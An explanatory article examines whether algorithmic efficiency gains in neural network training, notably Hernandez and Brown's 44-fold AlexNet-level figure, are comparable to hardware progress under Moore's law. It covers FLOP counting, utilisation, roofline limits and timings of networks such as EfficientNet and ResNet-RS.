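# Are Algorithmic Efficiency Gains in Machine Learning Comparable to Hardware Progress?

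## What is being compared, and how did the dispute arise?

Two kinds of progress make it cheaper to train a machine-learning model. Chip makers build hardware that does more arithmetic per second or per dollar, and researchers find network designs and training methods that need less arithmetic to reach the same result. Since 2020, several research groups have measured the saving in arithmetic and found that it grew faster than Moore's law, the trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as does, roughly, the computing power a dollar buys. Critics reply that the two rates measure different things and that comparing them overstates algorithmic progress.

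The answer matters to forecasters and to anyone who hopes to slow AI by restricting the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that if methods improve fast, leading companies can reach a given capability with much less computing power than today's methods would need, and others can soon follow. A limit on chips is also less effective if the computation required keeps shrinking.

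### Work, speed and time

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A count of FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures speed. The literature uses "FLOPs" for the work and "FLOPS" for the speed, and the guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) warns that confusing the two can lead to errors of a factor of ten.

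Even the FLOP count depends on convention. In a teaching slide from Netlib, a repository of numerical software, an addition or a multiplication counts as one FLOP, a division as four and a logarithm as eight. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Some papers count this multiply-add as one operation and others as two, so comparing their counts without adjusting for the difference can show a false twofold gain.

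Chip makers advertise a peak speed, which follows from the design of the chip. The reference page *peak FLOPS* works it out for Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI work. The H100 has 528 units for multiplying matrices, each does 1,024 FLOP per tick of the chip's clock, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second. Multiplying the three gives about 989 trillion FLOP/s. Real programs fall short of the peak, because parts of the chip sit idle while they wait for numbers to arrive from memory or for other work to finish. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a program achieves. Wall-clock time, the time a run takes by an ordinary clock, then follows:

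time = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

Suppose someone trains an old network and a new one on the same chip. The peak is the same in both runs, so it cancels when one divides the old time by the new:

speed-up = (old FLOP / new FLOP) × (new utilisation / old utilisation)

A study that counts operations reports only the first of these two ratios. To see how much the second can matter, suppose the chip has a peak of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and the new network needs a tenth of the old one's arithmetic.

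| Network | FLOP | Utilisation | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10¹⁸ | 50% | 20,000 s | |
| New | 10¹⁷ | 50% | 2,000 s | 10-fold |
| New | 10¹⁷ | 20% | 5,000 s | 4-fold |
| New | 10¹⁷ | 5% | 20,000 s | none |

In the last row, the chip does a tenth of the work but at a tenth of the speed, so the user waits as long as before.

Counting operations can also understate algorithmic progress. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, reports a small test of multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices. Three nested loops in plain Python took 130 to 140 seconds, and the numerical library NumPy took about 40 milliseconds. Both do nearly the same arithmetic, about two billion FLOP, so a study that counted operations would record almost no progress. Almost all of the 3,000-fold speed-up comes from keeping the processor busy with useful work.

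In large training runs, utilisation seems to change far less than that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated from only 22 models that it rose by a factor of about 1.1 per year. This is thin evidence on the point in dispute, because companies that run big clusters presumably choose designs that suit their chips. Their record cannot show what happens to utilisation when a researcher picks a design because it saves operations.

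### What the efficiency figures count

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The algorithmic efficiency gain is the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. The dispute centres on a figure from Hernandez and Brown (2020). Their paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, reports that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, compared with an 11-fold gain from Moore's law.

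Researchers often use a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since some base year. If a company uses 10²⁴ FLOP with methods five times as efficient as the base year's, its effective compute is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the old methods would have needed that much for the same result. On a chart of capability against training compute, a better method shifts the whole curve to the left by a constant factor. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is oversimplified, since it assumes the factor is the same for small and large training runs.

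Neither quantity measures running time, as OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown did the work, acknowledged. Its summary treats the dollar cost of training as a related measure that is less narrowly focused on algorithms, because better hardware, utilisation and cloud infrastructure also reduce it. It lists training speed as another separate measure. Excluding hardware was a sensible way to isolate the effect of better algorithms, but it makes the result difficult to compare with a hardware trend, because people buy chips to save time and money. Peak FLOP/s has the same weakness, since doubling a chip's peak does not halve the running time of a program that cannot keep the chip busy.

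### The price of compute and the amount of it

Arguments about "compute" often confuse its price with the amount people use. Cheaper chips raise price-performance, the FLOP/s that a dollar of hardware buys. Larger budgets buy more chips, or more time on them. The training compute of the largest runs depends on both, so if a dollar buys twice the computation and a company spends fifty times as many dollars, its largest run grows a hundredfold. Moore's law is relevant only to the doubling in computation per dollar. The distinction matters because the largest runs have grown much faster than chips have improved. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that their training compute has grown by a factor of 4.8 a year since 2020, with about a third of that growth coming from longer runs.

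A reader of *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* made a related mistake, asking whether hardware supplied 11 of the 44, which would leave a factor of only four for software. Another reader answered that Moore's law doesn't change how much compute an algorithm needs and only makes each unit of compute cheaper. The two factors therefore multiply, and training to AlexNet's level would have become 44 × 11, or 484, times cheaper if utilisation held steady. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* (2024) separates the factors in the same way for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that OpenAI could match GPT-3 with over 400 times less hardware. This includes a 170-fold reduction in the FLOP needed, with more efficient hardware accounting for the remaining factor of about 2.4.

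### Wentworth's argument

In June 2023, John Wentworth's LessWrong post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* compared algorithmic progress with the growth of the largest training runs. That growth reflects bigger budgets as well as better hardware, so it is much harder to outpace than Moore's law.

By Wentworth's account, scaling had clearly outpaced algorithmic progress a few years earlier. OpenAI had estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while algorithmic progress halved the compute required for a given level of performance only every 16 months. Scaling then slowed. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that held the record for training compute in 2017, used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and six years later forecasters estimated that GPT-4 had used only ten to twenty times as much. Newer estimates were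 that the compute used in the largest runs doubled about every 10 months and the compute required for image recognition halved about every 9 months.

That works out to growth of 2.3 times a year and a saving of 2.5 times a year, though Wentworth notes large error bars on the algorithmic figure. Image recognition alone therefore gives a tie. Language models shift the comparison in favor of algorithms, but Wentworth knew of no careful analysis of them and judged by eye. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that used its compute better by training on more data, seemed worth at least a factor of four. Fine-tuning and better prompting, such as asking a model to reason step by step, added to that. Wentworth counts all of these gains as algorithmic because they get better results out of the same compute.

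Some readers objected to counting Chinchilla as algorithmic progress, since more data looked to them like another form of scale. Wentworth's side replied that the discovery was that the data had to grow, and that anyone who disliked the word "algorithmic" could say "non-compute" instead. The forecast survives that change of wording, but the concept becomes broader, because "everything except compute" includes more than most people have in mind when they hear that algorithms are improving.

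A more serious comment was that better hardware also helps produce better algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and cheap chips let them run more. One reader recalled that DeepMind tried about 17 configurations before AlphaGo worked, and might not have bothered at twice the price. Another argued that comparisons of this sort assume faster hardware only speeds up the finished algorithm, so they can give only a lower bound on hardware's contribution. On this view, they are useful for forecasting but not for working out what would have happened if chips had stopped improving in 2011. The point is sound, but it concerns how to divide the credit between hardware and algorithms. It doesn't settle how fast the required compute has been falling, or whether that rate is comparable to the rate at which chips improve.

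### The objection

The objection to the 44-fold figure came in another LessWrong thread in 2023, under an essay that scored old predictions by the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The essay judged Hanson closer to the truth about the importance of raw computing power. One commenter objected that algorithmic progress was now well ahead of compute growth. Someone replied that in computer vision, compute had grown about fourfold a year, while the compute required for a given level of performance had fallen by between 1.3-fold and tenfold a year, so the two rates were roughly equal. The first commenter accepted the correction and said they had probably remembered the top of the range.

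One participant in the thread also made a narrower claim, that over any given period better algorithms had improved performance more than cheaper compute had. Another agreed but thought this understated hardware's role. By this second participant's figures, algorithms provided a 44-fold gain between 2012 and 2020 and the falling price of compute provided a smaller one, but the total compute used in a training run rose more than 10,000-fold, mostly because people spent more.

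A commenter then called it ridiculous to read the 44 as a general improvement in algorithms. The commenter argued that it was a gain in one measure, FLOP, that did not translate directly to wall-clock time and that sparsity techniques already offered. General algorithmic efficiency, in the commenter's view, had hardly improved compared with hardware. When someone who did not disagree asked for a fuller explanation, the commenter compared the result to compressing an image slightly more each year with a different program, never the best one available, even though better ones had existed from the start, and then plotting the shrinking file size as a general gain in software efficiency. The commenter contrasted this with Moore's law, which improves a wide variety of software.

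The analogy is vivid but presupposes much of what it is meant to show. A smaller file takes up less space, whatever one calls the achievement. The remark about better compressors is also a historical claim, because it implies that someone in 2012 could have matched AlexNet with far less arithmetic by using techniques that were already available.

The objection contains four independent claims. One, about training time, is that newer networks need 44 times fewer operations but do not train 44 times faster. By the formula above, this would mean that utilisation fell, which anyone can check by timing the training of both networks on the same chip.

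Sparsity means leaving out connections or computations that a dense network would have. If the efficient image networks save operations mainly in this way, and researchers already knew how to do it, then most of the 44-fold gain comes from an old idea rather than new algorithms. The same caution should apply to hardware figures. Nvidia quotes twice the speed for the H100 when two of every four values are zero, although the chip does no more arithmetic (see *peak FLOPS*).

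The complaint about an uncompressed image is that a wasteful baseline makes any later method look good. AlexNet may have been such a baseline. But the choice of baseline can also shrink the measured gain. A reader of Wentworth's post wanted to run the test in reverse, asking how much training AlexNet would need to match the best current networks, and wondered whether any feasible amount would be enough. If not, the gain measured at that higher level of performance has no finite size.

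The remaining issue is generality. A faster processor helps weather models and databases as well as neural networks, whereas a better image network helps with images. OpenAI's claim was narrower than the one the commenter attacked. Its announcement, quoted in *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, limited the conclusion to "AI tasks with high levels of recent investment". Chips are not perfectly general either. The H100 reaches its 989 trillion FLOP/s only when it multiplies matrices in a low-precision number format, and its peak for ordinary arithmetic at standard precision is about 67 trillion.

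## How was the 44-fold efficiency gain measured?

Computer scientists usually judge an algorithm by how its workload grows with the size of the problem. To sort a list of n items, some methods need on the order of n² steps, while quicksort averages about n log n. This kind of analysis is hard to apply to neural networks because nobody can say beforehand how much training a network will need to reach a given accuracy. Researchers therefore tend to report new records in accuracy and ignore the computation needed to reach them. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown instead held accuracy fixed at AlexNet's level.

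### The target and the formula

Hernandez and Brown measured the gain on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with about 1.28 million for training. They trained a copy of AlexNet from public code and defined "AlexNet-level" performance as the copy's top-5 accuracy, 79.1%. Top-5 accuracy is the share of new photographs for which one of a network's five guesses at the category is correct. The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0%, and some of the gap may come from differences in how the two teams tested.

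They then trained later networks, mostly from public code with its suggested settings, and noted the epoch in which each one first reached the target. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The compute follows from three numbers:

training FLOP = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs to target

Five of the fifteen later networks in the comparison set a new low for training compute when they appeared. Dividing AlexNet's epochs and FLOP per image by theirs shows how much of each gain came from fewer epochs and how much from fewer FLOP per image.

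| Network | Year | Epochs to target | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from fewer FLOP per image | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

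GoogLeNet uses 2.6 times as many FLOP per image as AlexNet but needs less total training compute, because it reaches AlexNet's accuracy in 8 epochs instead of 90. ShuffleNet v1's gain comes more from using fewer FLOP per image (a factor of 5.5) than from training for fewer epochs (a factor of 3.8). EfficientNet's 44-fold gain, the largest, comes mostly from training for fewer epochs (a factor of about 22), with only a factor of 2 from using fewer FLOP per image.

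The split also matters for running time, because training for fewer epochs saves time on any chip, while using fewer FLOP per image saves time only if utilisation does not fall enough to cancel the gain.

The trend through these networks is less smooth than its 16-month doubling time suggests. No network improved on GoogLeNet between September 2014 and April 2017, and then the gain rose from 4.3-fold to 44-fold in about two years. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) list MobileNet and ShuffleNet among networks hand-crafted for mobile phones, and they call their own b0 network "mobile-size". These networks had to run with little compute, and they also turned out to need little compute to train to AlexNet's level, though that was not the designers' main aim.

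The 44-fold gain is for the best network available at one level of accuracy, that of AlexNet, and a typical network of 2019 would show a smaller gain. VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50 needed more compute than AlexNet to reach that accuracy, and ResNet-50, the standard image network of the late 2010s, needed a little less than half as much as AlexNet. All three end up more accurate than AlexNet, but they are larger than this target requires. When Hernandez and Brown shrank a ResNet-50 to a more suitable size, the compute it needed to reach the target fell by another factor of 2.1.

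### Checking a row

The appendix lists AlexNet at 90 epochs, 0.77 billion FLOP per image and a total of 266.1 "teraflop/s-days". A teraflop/s-day is the work that a machine does in a day at 10¹² FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Put AlexNet's numbers into the formula and the answer is 8.87 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or about one teraflop/s-day. The printed total comes out only with an extra factor of three and a different unit:

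3 × 90 × (0.77 × 10⁹) × (1.28 × 10⁶) = 266 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

The factor of three is standard because, after a network processes an image, a backward pass works out how to correct the network's weights, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The appendix column is mislabelled as teraflop/s-days when its values are in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP, so copying it with its heading overstates the compute 86-fold. AlexNet needed 3.1 teraflop/s-days and EfficientNet-b0 needed 0.069, which are the values in OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public page for tracking new records.

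The counting tool, *pytorch-OpCounter* by the GitHub user Lyken17, also returns multiply-adds. Counting each as two operations gives AlexNet a total of about 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. OpenAI's earlier *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives two similar estimates. Multiplying both factors gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷, and a calculation from the hardware, two graphics cards running for five or six days at an assumed third of their peak speed, gave 5.0 × 10¹⁷.

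These factors don't change the ratio, because they apply equally to every network and cancel. EfficientNet's 0.39 billion FLOP per image comes from its designers, Tan and Le, and not from the counting tool, but it also counts multiply-adds. We can tell because the same table in their paper puts ResNet-50 at 4.1 billion, close to the tool's 3.86 billion. Dividing 266 by 6.0 gives 44.

### How easily the number moves

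EfficientNet's gain came mostly from needing fewer epochs of training, so the 44-fold figure depends mainly on the epoch count. That count is read from a learning curve and half a dozen choices affect it, so it is less certain than the FLOP per image. Two careful people would get nearly the same FLOP per image because it follows from the network's design.

AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the last 28 epochs added only 0.3 percentage points. Because the target is AlexNet's final accuracy, the measurement includes the compute spent on those last epochs, whereas newer networks pass the same level while they are still improving fast. Hernandez and Brown point out that the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold if the original researchers had stopped at epoch 62, but they saw no simple way to avoid this problem.

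EfficientNet reached the target in 4 epochs, so few that rounding matters: a fifth would have cut the gain from 44 to 36. Hernandez and Brown got this figure from Mingxing Tan, one of the network's designers, rather than running the network themselves. Tan's run used a one-epoch warm-up, the opening phase of training in which the network is adjusted in smaller steps. The usual five-epoch warm-up would have lasted longer than the whole run to the target. EfficientNet also had its own training recipe, including a different optimiser and automatically chosen distortions of the training images, so the increase from 25 to 44 reflects both a better network and a better recipe. Both count as algorithmic progress, but the older networks might also have trained more efficiently with a recipe made for them.

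The learning rate had an even larger effect. It sets how far each correction moves the network's weights, and researchers lower it as training goes on. In the first attempts, it dropped tenfold every 30 epochs, and many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy in exactly epoch 31, right after the first drop. Hernandez and Brown then lowered it gradually for every network they trained except AlexNet, which kept its original schedule. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. If GoogLeNet had reached AlexNet's accuracy in epoch 31 instead of epoch 8, its gain would have been 1.1 instead of 4.3. The adjustment is defensible, because someone who wanted only AlexNet's accuracy would choose a schedule that gets there quickly. But the choice of schedule can change the result as much as two or three years of progress at the measured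 rate.

The count also covers only the final training run and leaves out the compute used to find the design. Tan and Le found EfficientNet-b0 with an automated search that scored candidate networks on accuracy and on how few FLOP they needed. They chose FLOP over running time because they had no particular chip in mind. Since the search favored networks with low FLOP counts, it is unsurprising that EfficientNet set the record on that measure. Searches can also use a lot of compute. OpenAI estimated that an early one, from a different project, trained 12,800 small networks and used about 4,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. However, a search happens once and everyone can use the result, and designing by hand involves failed runs too. Some improvements also reduce this uncounted compute by making a network less sensitive to its settings.

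### The choice of threshold

Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate might depend on the accuracy target, so they made what they called a shallow check at ResNet-50's accuracy, 92.9%. They found a tenfold gain in four years and a doubling time of 17 months, close to the 16 months at AlexNet's level.

That second result is hard to reproduce. The larger EfficientNet-b1 took 71 epochs to reach ResNet-50's level, at 0.70 billion FLOP per image. If ResNet-50 trained for the usual 90 epochs at 3.86 billion FLOP per image, the gain is about sevenfold. Over four years, a sevenfold gain fits a 17-month doubling time, whereas a tenfold gain would mean doubling every 14 or 15 months. The tracking page lists 17 teraflop/s-days against 0.75, a 23-fold gain, but prints "10" beside it. The check probably does show a broadly similar rate, but it is weak evidence.

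The fullest criticism comes from Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. An easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, they argue, because an old network can reach it with a moderate amount of extra compute. A hard target makes algorithms look like everything, because an old network might never get there at any price. They estimated how quickly the compute needed for several levels of top-1 accuracy, which counts only a network's first guess, had halved:

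| Top-1 accuracy | Months for the required compute to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

From this, Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the answer can vary about tenfold with the threshold. Nearly all of that variation is in the last row. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time falls by less than a third, which is modest given the other uncertainties. The 88% threshold was at the limit of what networks could do when they wrote. Taken literally, that row means that the compute required fell more than 200,000-fold a year, which is not a believable rate of progress. Estimates of this type still have the same problem. Epoch AI notes that fitting a line to the few models at one level of capability has occasionally produced rates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year.

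Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a threshold by fitting a single equation to published results for 124 image networks, relating accuracy to compute, data and year of publication. Their best estimate is that the compute required for a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% range of about 4 to 25 months. The 16-month figure lies inside that range, so the two studies are consistent.

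Their explanations for the gap between nine and sixteen months are less convincing. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low threshold. But their own estimate at 60% accuracy, slightly below the level they give for AlexNet, is 7.7 months, so a low threshold doesn't produce a slow rate in their data. The other is that Hernandez and Brown ran old networks on modern software libraries, which would make those networks look more efficient. A faster library shortens a run but doesn't change the number of operations, so this could matter only where someone infers compute from hours on a chip. Retraining networks to a fixed target and collecting published results at full accuracy are different procedures, so a twofold disagreement between their results is not alarming.

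### The case that 44 is too low

Hernandez and Brown thought their figure was more likely to understate progress than to exaggerate it, mainly because the count starts at AlexNet, which itself did something no earlier system could do. Reaching the same accuracy in 2012 by scaling up older methods might have taken an enormous amount of compute, and the 44-fold figure leaves out the compute that AlexNet saved. For comparison, they think that scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, until it matched AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute or more. They suggest that new capabilities in general might represent a 100-fold gain or more.

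This is a reasonable argument about the direction of the error, but nobody has measured the error's size. It also raises the threshold problem again. If the comparison goes back far enough, the old method is brute-force search, and the gain is astronomical but means little. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge this and recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute in such cases. The comparison with hardware is difficult because Moore's law has no equivalent term, since a chip that does twice the arithmetic per dollar is twice as good whether or not anyone uses it for something new.

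They also give two smaller reasons why the 44-fold figure may be too low. Researchers tune their networks for final accuracy, so only AlexNet was tuned for AlexNet's accuracy, and the later networks could probably have reached it sooner with some tuning. The copy of AlexNet also seems to have started from better initial weights than the original, which would make the baseline look stronger than it was in 2012.

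The FLOP count omits lower-precision arithmetic, better low-level code for graphics chips, and higher utilisation, all of which made training faster or cheaper. Including them would increase software's measured gains in any comparison of time or money, and the dollar cost of training to ResNet-50's level fell much further than the FLOP count. But including them doesn't resolve the critics' complaint about running time, because switching to a new network that suits the hardware poorly can still lower utilisation.

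### Other tasks, and the comparison with Moore's law

Outside image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found faster gains over shorter periods.

| Task | Older system | Newer system | Gain in training compute | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61-fold | 3 years |
| English–French translation | GNMT | Transformer | 9-fold | 1 year |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8-fold | 1 year |
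| Dota 2, a video game | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five, retrained | 5-fold | 2 months |

The 61 comes from published compute totals and the Transformer's learning curve. Seq2Seq used about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ in total but matched Seq2Seq's translation score a fifth of the way through, after 6.6 × 10¹⁷, which is 61 times less than Seq2Seq used. However, the OpenAI tracking page shows that the Seq2Seq entry is an ensemble, meaning several networks that translate together. An earlier OpenAI estimate for Seq2Seq is 7.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a fifth of the figure behind the 61, and the difference is about what one would expect between one network and an ensemble of five or six. The comparison is fair in that the ensemble did achieve the score the Transformer matched, but an ensemble takes a lot of compute to gain the last few points, and much of the 61 probably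 reflects that.

The gains in games come from single research groups improving their own systems, so they are a weak guide to the pace of a whole field. The Dota figure also compares unequal training tasks. The game's makers changed the rules about every two weeks during the original OpenAI Five's ten months of training, so it used some of its compute to adapt. The retrained version learned only the final rules.

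Of these results, only the one for AlexNet's accuracy spans seven years and includes several networks in between. OpenAI set up its tracking page so that other researchers could extend the series, but as of January 2025 nobody had changed it since June 2020.

The 11-fold hardware gain used for comparison was calculated from an assumed rate of progress, not measured. A footnote in OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* shows that it assumes a doubling every two years, which over seven years gives 2³·⁵, or about 11. Hernandez and Brown called Moore's law "obviously a more general trend" than the one they had found. Their trend had a second condition besides heavy investment, which was that the field agreed there had been large progress on the task. They recognized that the investment condition was weak because money tends to go to problems where progress is already being made. They had some hope that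 the efficiency gain would carry over to other tasks, since the techniques behind it, including sparsity and better ways of scaling a network, are not specific to images. But they thought the gain might be small for certain reasoning tasks.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" applies its efficiency gain to the largest training runs once, in a part it describes as more speculative. The compute used in those runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and the efficiency gain up to 2018 was 25-fold. Multiplying the two gave an estimated 7.5 million-fold growth in effective compute. This extends a saving measured on small image networks to systems like AlphaZero, which used vastly more compute. The paper defends this by pointing to faster efficiency gains in translation and games, but says it is uncertain whether hardware or algorithms contributed more to the largest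 experiments.

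## Do fewer operations mean less time on a real chip?

The critic on LessWrong objected that EfficientNet-b0's 44-fold saving in operations over AlexNet does not carry over to running time. The critic was mostly right about the large chips used to train networks, where a rough estimate from published timings puts the saving in time at only two- to threefold. But the gap between the two savings depends on the chip and on the kind of arithmetic a network does, and some important advances have reduced running time by more than they reduced operations.

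### Memory traffic and the roofline

Memory is slow compared with the arithmetic of a modern chip. Nvidia's H100 can do 989 trillion FLOP/s on matrices, but its memory bandwidth, the rate at which its main memory supplies data, is only about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. To use the chip's full arithmetic speed, a program has to do about 295 FLOP for every byte it moves.

The number of operations a program does per byte moved to or from memory is its arithmetic intensity. The roofline model uses this number to estimate the program's highest possible speed:

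highest FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

A graph of speed against intensity slopes upward and then flattens at the chip's peak, like the outline of a roof. A program with an intensity of 10 can reach 33.5 trillion FLOP/s on an H100, or 3.4% of the peak. Halving its operations without reducing the bytes it moves also halves its intensity, and therefore the speed it can reach, so it takes as long as before.

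Real programs often fall below this ceiling. One reason is that most of a modern chip's peak speed comes from units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and a calculation too small to fill a block wastes the rest of it. *Making EfficientNet More Efficient* (Masters, Labatie and colleagues, 2021) cites this waste, along with extra data movement, as a reason that designs with low operation counts run slower on fast hardware than those counts suggest.

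Fewer operations can also fail to save time because the software needs time to send each job to the chip. Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Framework Tax*, timed trained models on small batches, meaning only a few inputs at once. The running time stayed constant however many operations the model did, because the graphics processing unit (GPU) finished each job before the software had sent the next. Wider layers, for example, added operations without adding time. Training usually involves large batches, which keep the GPU busy while the software sends more work, so this delay matters more when using a model than when training one.

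### A depthwise convolution on a GPU

An image network stores its intermediate results, or activations, as a stack of grids called channels. A full 3×3 convolution computes each new value from a 3×3 patch in every channel. A depthwise convolution uses a patch from only one channel. A pointwise convolution then combines the values at each position across all channels. MobileNet, ShuffleNet and EfficientNet use depthwise convolutions to save operations.

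Masters and colleagues give a formula for the arithmetic intensity of these layers. When the filter visits every position in the grid, it reduces to

multiply-adds per value moved = Gk² × Bf² / (Gk² + Bf²)

G is the number of channels that each filter combines, k is the width of the filter, f is the width of the grid and B is the number of images in the batch. For 64 images on grids 14 values wide, Bf² is 12,544. A full 3×3 convolution over 256 channels has Gk² = 2,304, so the formula gives about 1,950 multiply-adds per value. A 3×3 depthwise convolution has G = 1, which gives about 9 multiply-adds per value.

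The formula counts the activations once, but the chip has to read a layer's input and write its output. The table below counts both, at two bytes per number. It applies the roofline to an H100 that reads every input from main memory and writes every output back to it.

| Layer (256 channels) | Multiply-adds | FLOP per byte | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 3×3 | 7,400 million | 1,055 | 15 microseconds |
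| Depthwise 3×3 | 29 million | 4.5 | 3.8 microseconds |
| Pointwise 1×1 | 822 million | 127 | 3.9 microseconds |

The depthwise layer can use at most 1.5% of the chip's peak, and it may not reach that, because each filter multiplies only nine pairs of numbers, too few to fill the matrix units. Replacing the full convolution with the depthwise and pointwise pair cuts the operations almost ninefold, but it cuts the time only from 15 microseconds to 7.7. A chip that keeps more of the data close to its arithmetic units can beat these times.

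Early software made the problem much worse. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Diagonalwise Refactorization*, trained MobileNet on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, using the Caffe software framework. The depthwise layers accounted for 3% of the multiply-adds but 83% of the training time, because Caffe processed one channel at a time and so sent the card a long series of tiny jobs.

Qin and colleagues fixed this by adding operations. They placed the small filters for a group of channels along the diagonal of a large matrix, filled the rest with zeros and ran the result as an ordinary full convolution. Most of the multiplications were now by zero, yet MobileNet trained 8.4 times faster in Caffe and 5.4 times faster in PyTorch, another framework. In TensorFlow, which already had special code for depthwise layers, it trained 1.4 times faster.

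Part of the gap between operations and time came from bad code. Before the fix, a batch of 64 images took 2,990 milliseconds in Caffe and 241 in TensorFlow, a twelvefold difference for one network on one card. But even in TensorFlow, the depthwise layers saved little time. Full convolutions in their place took only 6% longer, despite the extra arithmetic.

### Timings of whole networks

EfficientNet-b0 uses about a tenth as many operations as ResNet-50 and is slightly more accurate, but it ran slightly slower on a P40, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. In *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2020) measured 510 images per second for EfficientNet-b0 and 536 for ResNet-50.

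Larger networks showed a bigger gap. Lee and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points of the larger EfficientNet-B4's. Their ResNet-50 was still more than three times as fast, processing 312 images per second against 95. Part of the accuracy gain came from training it to imitate the outputs of EfficientNet-B7, a member of the slower family.

Those figures are for inference, or running a network after training. Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) timed training in *Revisiting ResNets*. They updated the 2015 ResNet design with modern training methods, two small changes to its layers, and a different way of scaling it up. The resulting ResNet-RS-350 matches the accuracy of EfficientNet-B6.

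| | ResNet-RS-350 | EfficientNet-B6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (first guess) | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| FLOP per image | 69 billion | 38 billion |
| Parameters | 164 million | 43 million |
| Memory in training | 7.3 GB | 16.6 GB |
| Time per step, TPUv3 | 1.1 s | 3.0 s |
| Time per step, V100 | 4.7 s | 15.7 s |

ResNet-RS-350 does 1.8 times as much arithmetic as EfficientNet-B6, yet it trains 2.7 times faster on the TPUv3, a Google chip for AI work, and 3.3 times faster on Nvidia's V100. If training takes three times the FLOP of a forward pass and each TPUv3 chip peaks at 123 trillion FLOP/s, ResNet-RS-350 ran at about 39% of the peak and EfficientNet-B6 at about 8%.

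Bello and colleagues attribute the difference to EfficientNet's depthwise convolutions, which do little arithmetic on large activations. Those activations are also why EfficientNet-B6 needs more than twice the memory although it has about a quarter of the parameters. The pattern also holds for small networks. A ResNet-RS-50 that works on smaller images is more accurate than EfficientNet-B0 and takes two-thirds of the time per training step on a V100, although it does almost six times the FLOP.

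Tan and Le, who designed EfficientNet, came to much the same conclusion in *EfficientNetV2* (2021). They replaced EfficientNet-B4's depthwise blocks with full convolutions, starting from the layers nearest the image. Their FLOP figures count a multiply-add as one operation, whereas Bello's team counts it as two.

| Stages with full convolutions | FLOP per image | V100, images/s | TPUv3, images/s per core | Accuracy |
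|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 billion | 155 | 262 | 82.8% |
| 1–3 | 7.5 billion | 216 | 362 | 83.1% |
| 1–5 | 21.3 billion | 223 | 327 | 83.1% |
| 1–7 (all) | 34.4 billion | 206 | 254 | 81.7% |

Using full convolutions in the first three stages adds two-thirds more FLOP but makes training nearly 40% faster. Early layers have large grids and few channels, so a full convolution there adds relatively little arithmetic and suits the hardware much better. In late layers, which have many channels, it adds too much arithmetic to be worthwhile. The version with full convolutions everywhere still runs at about the same speed as the original, despite doing more than seven times the arithmetic.

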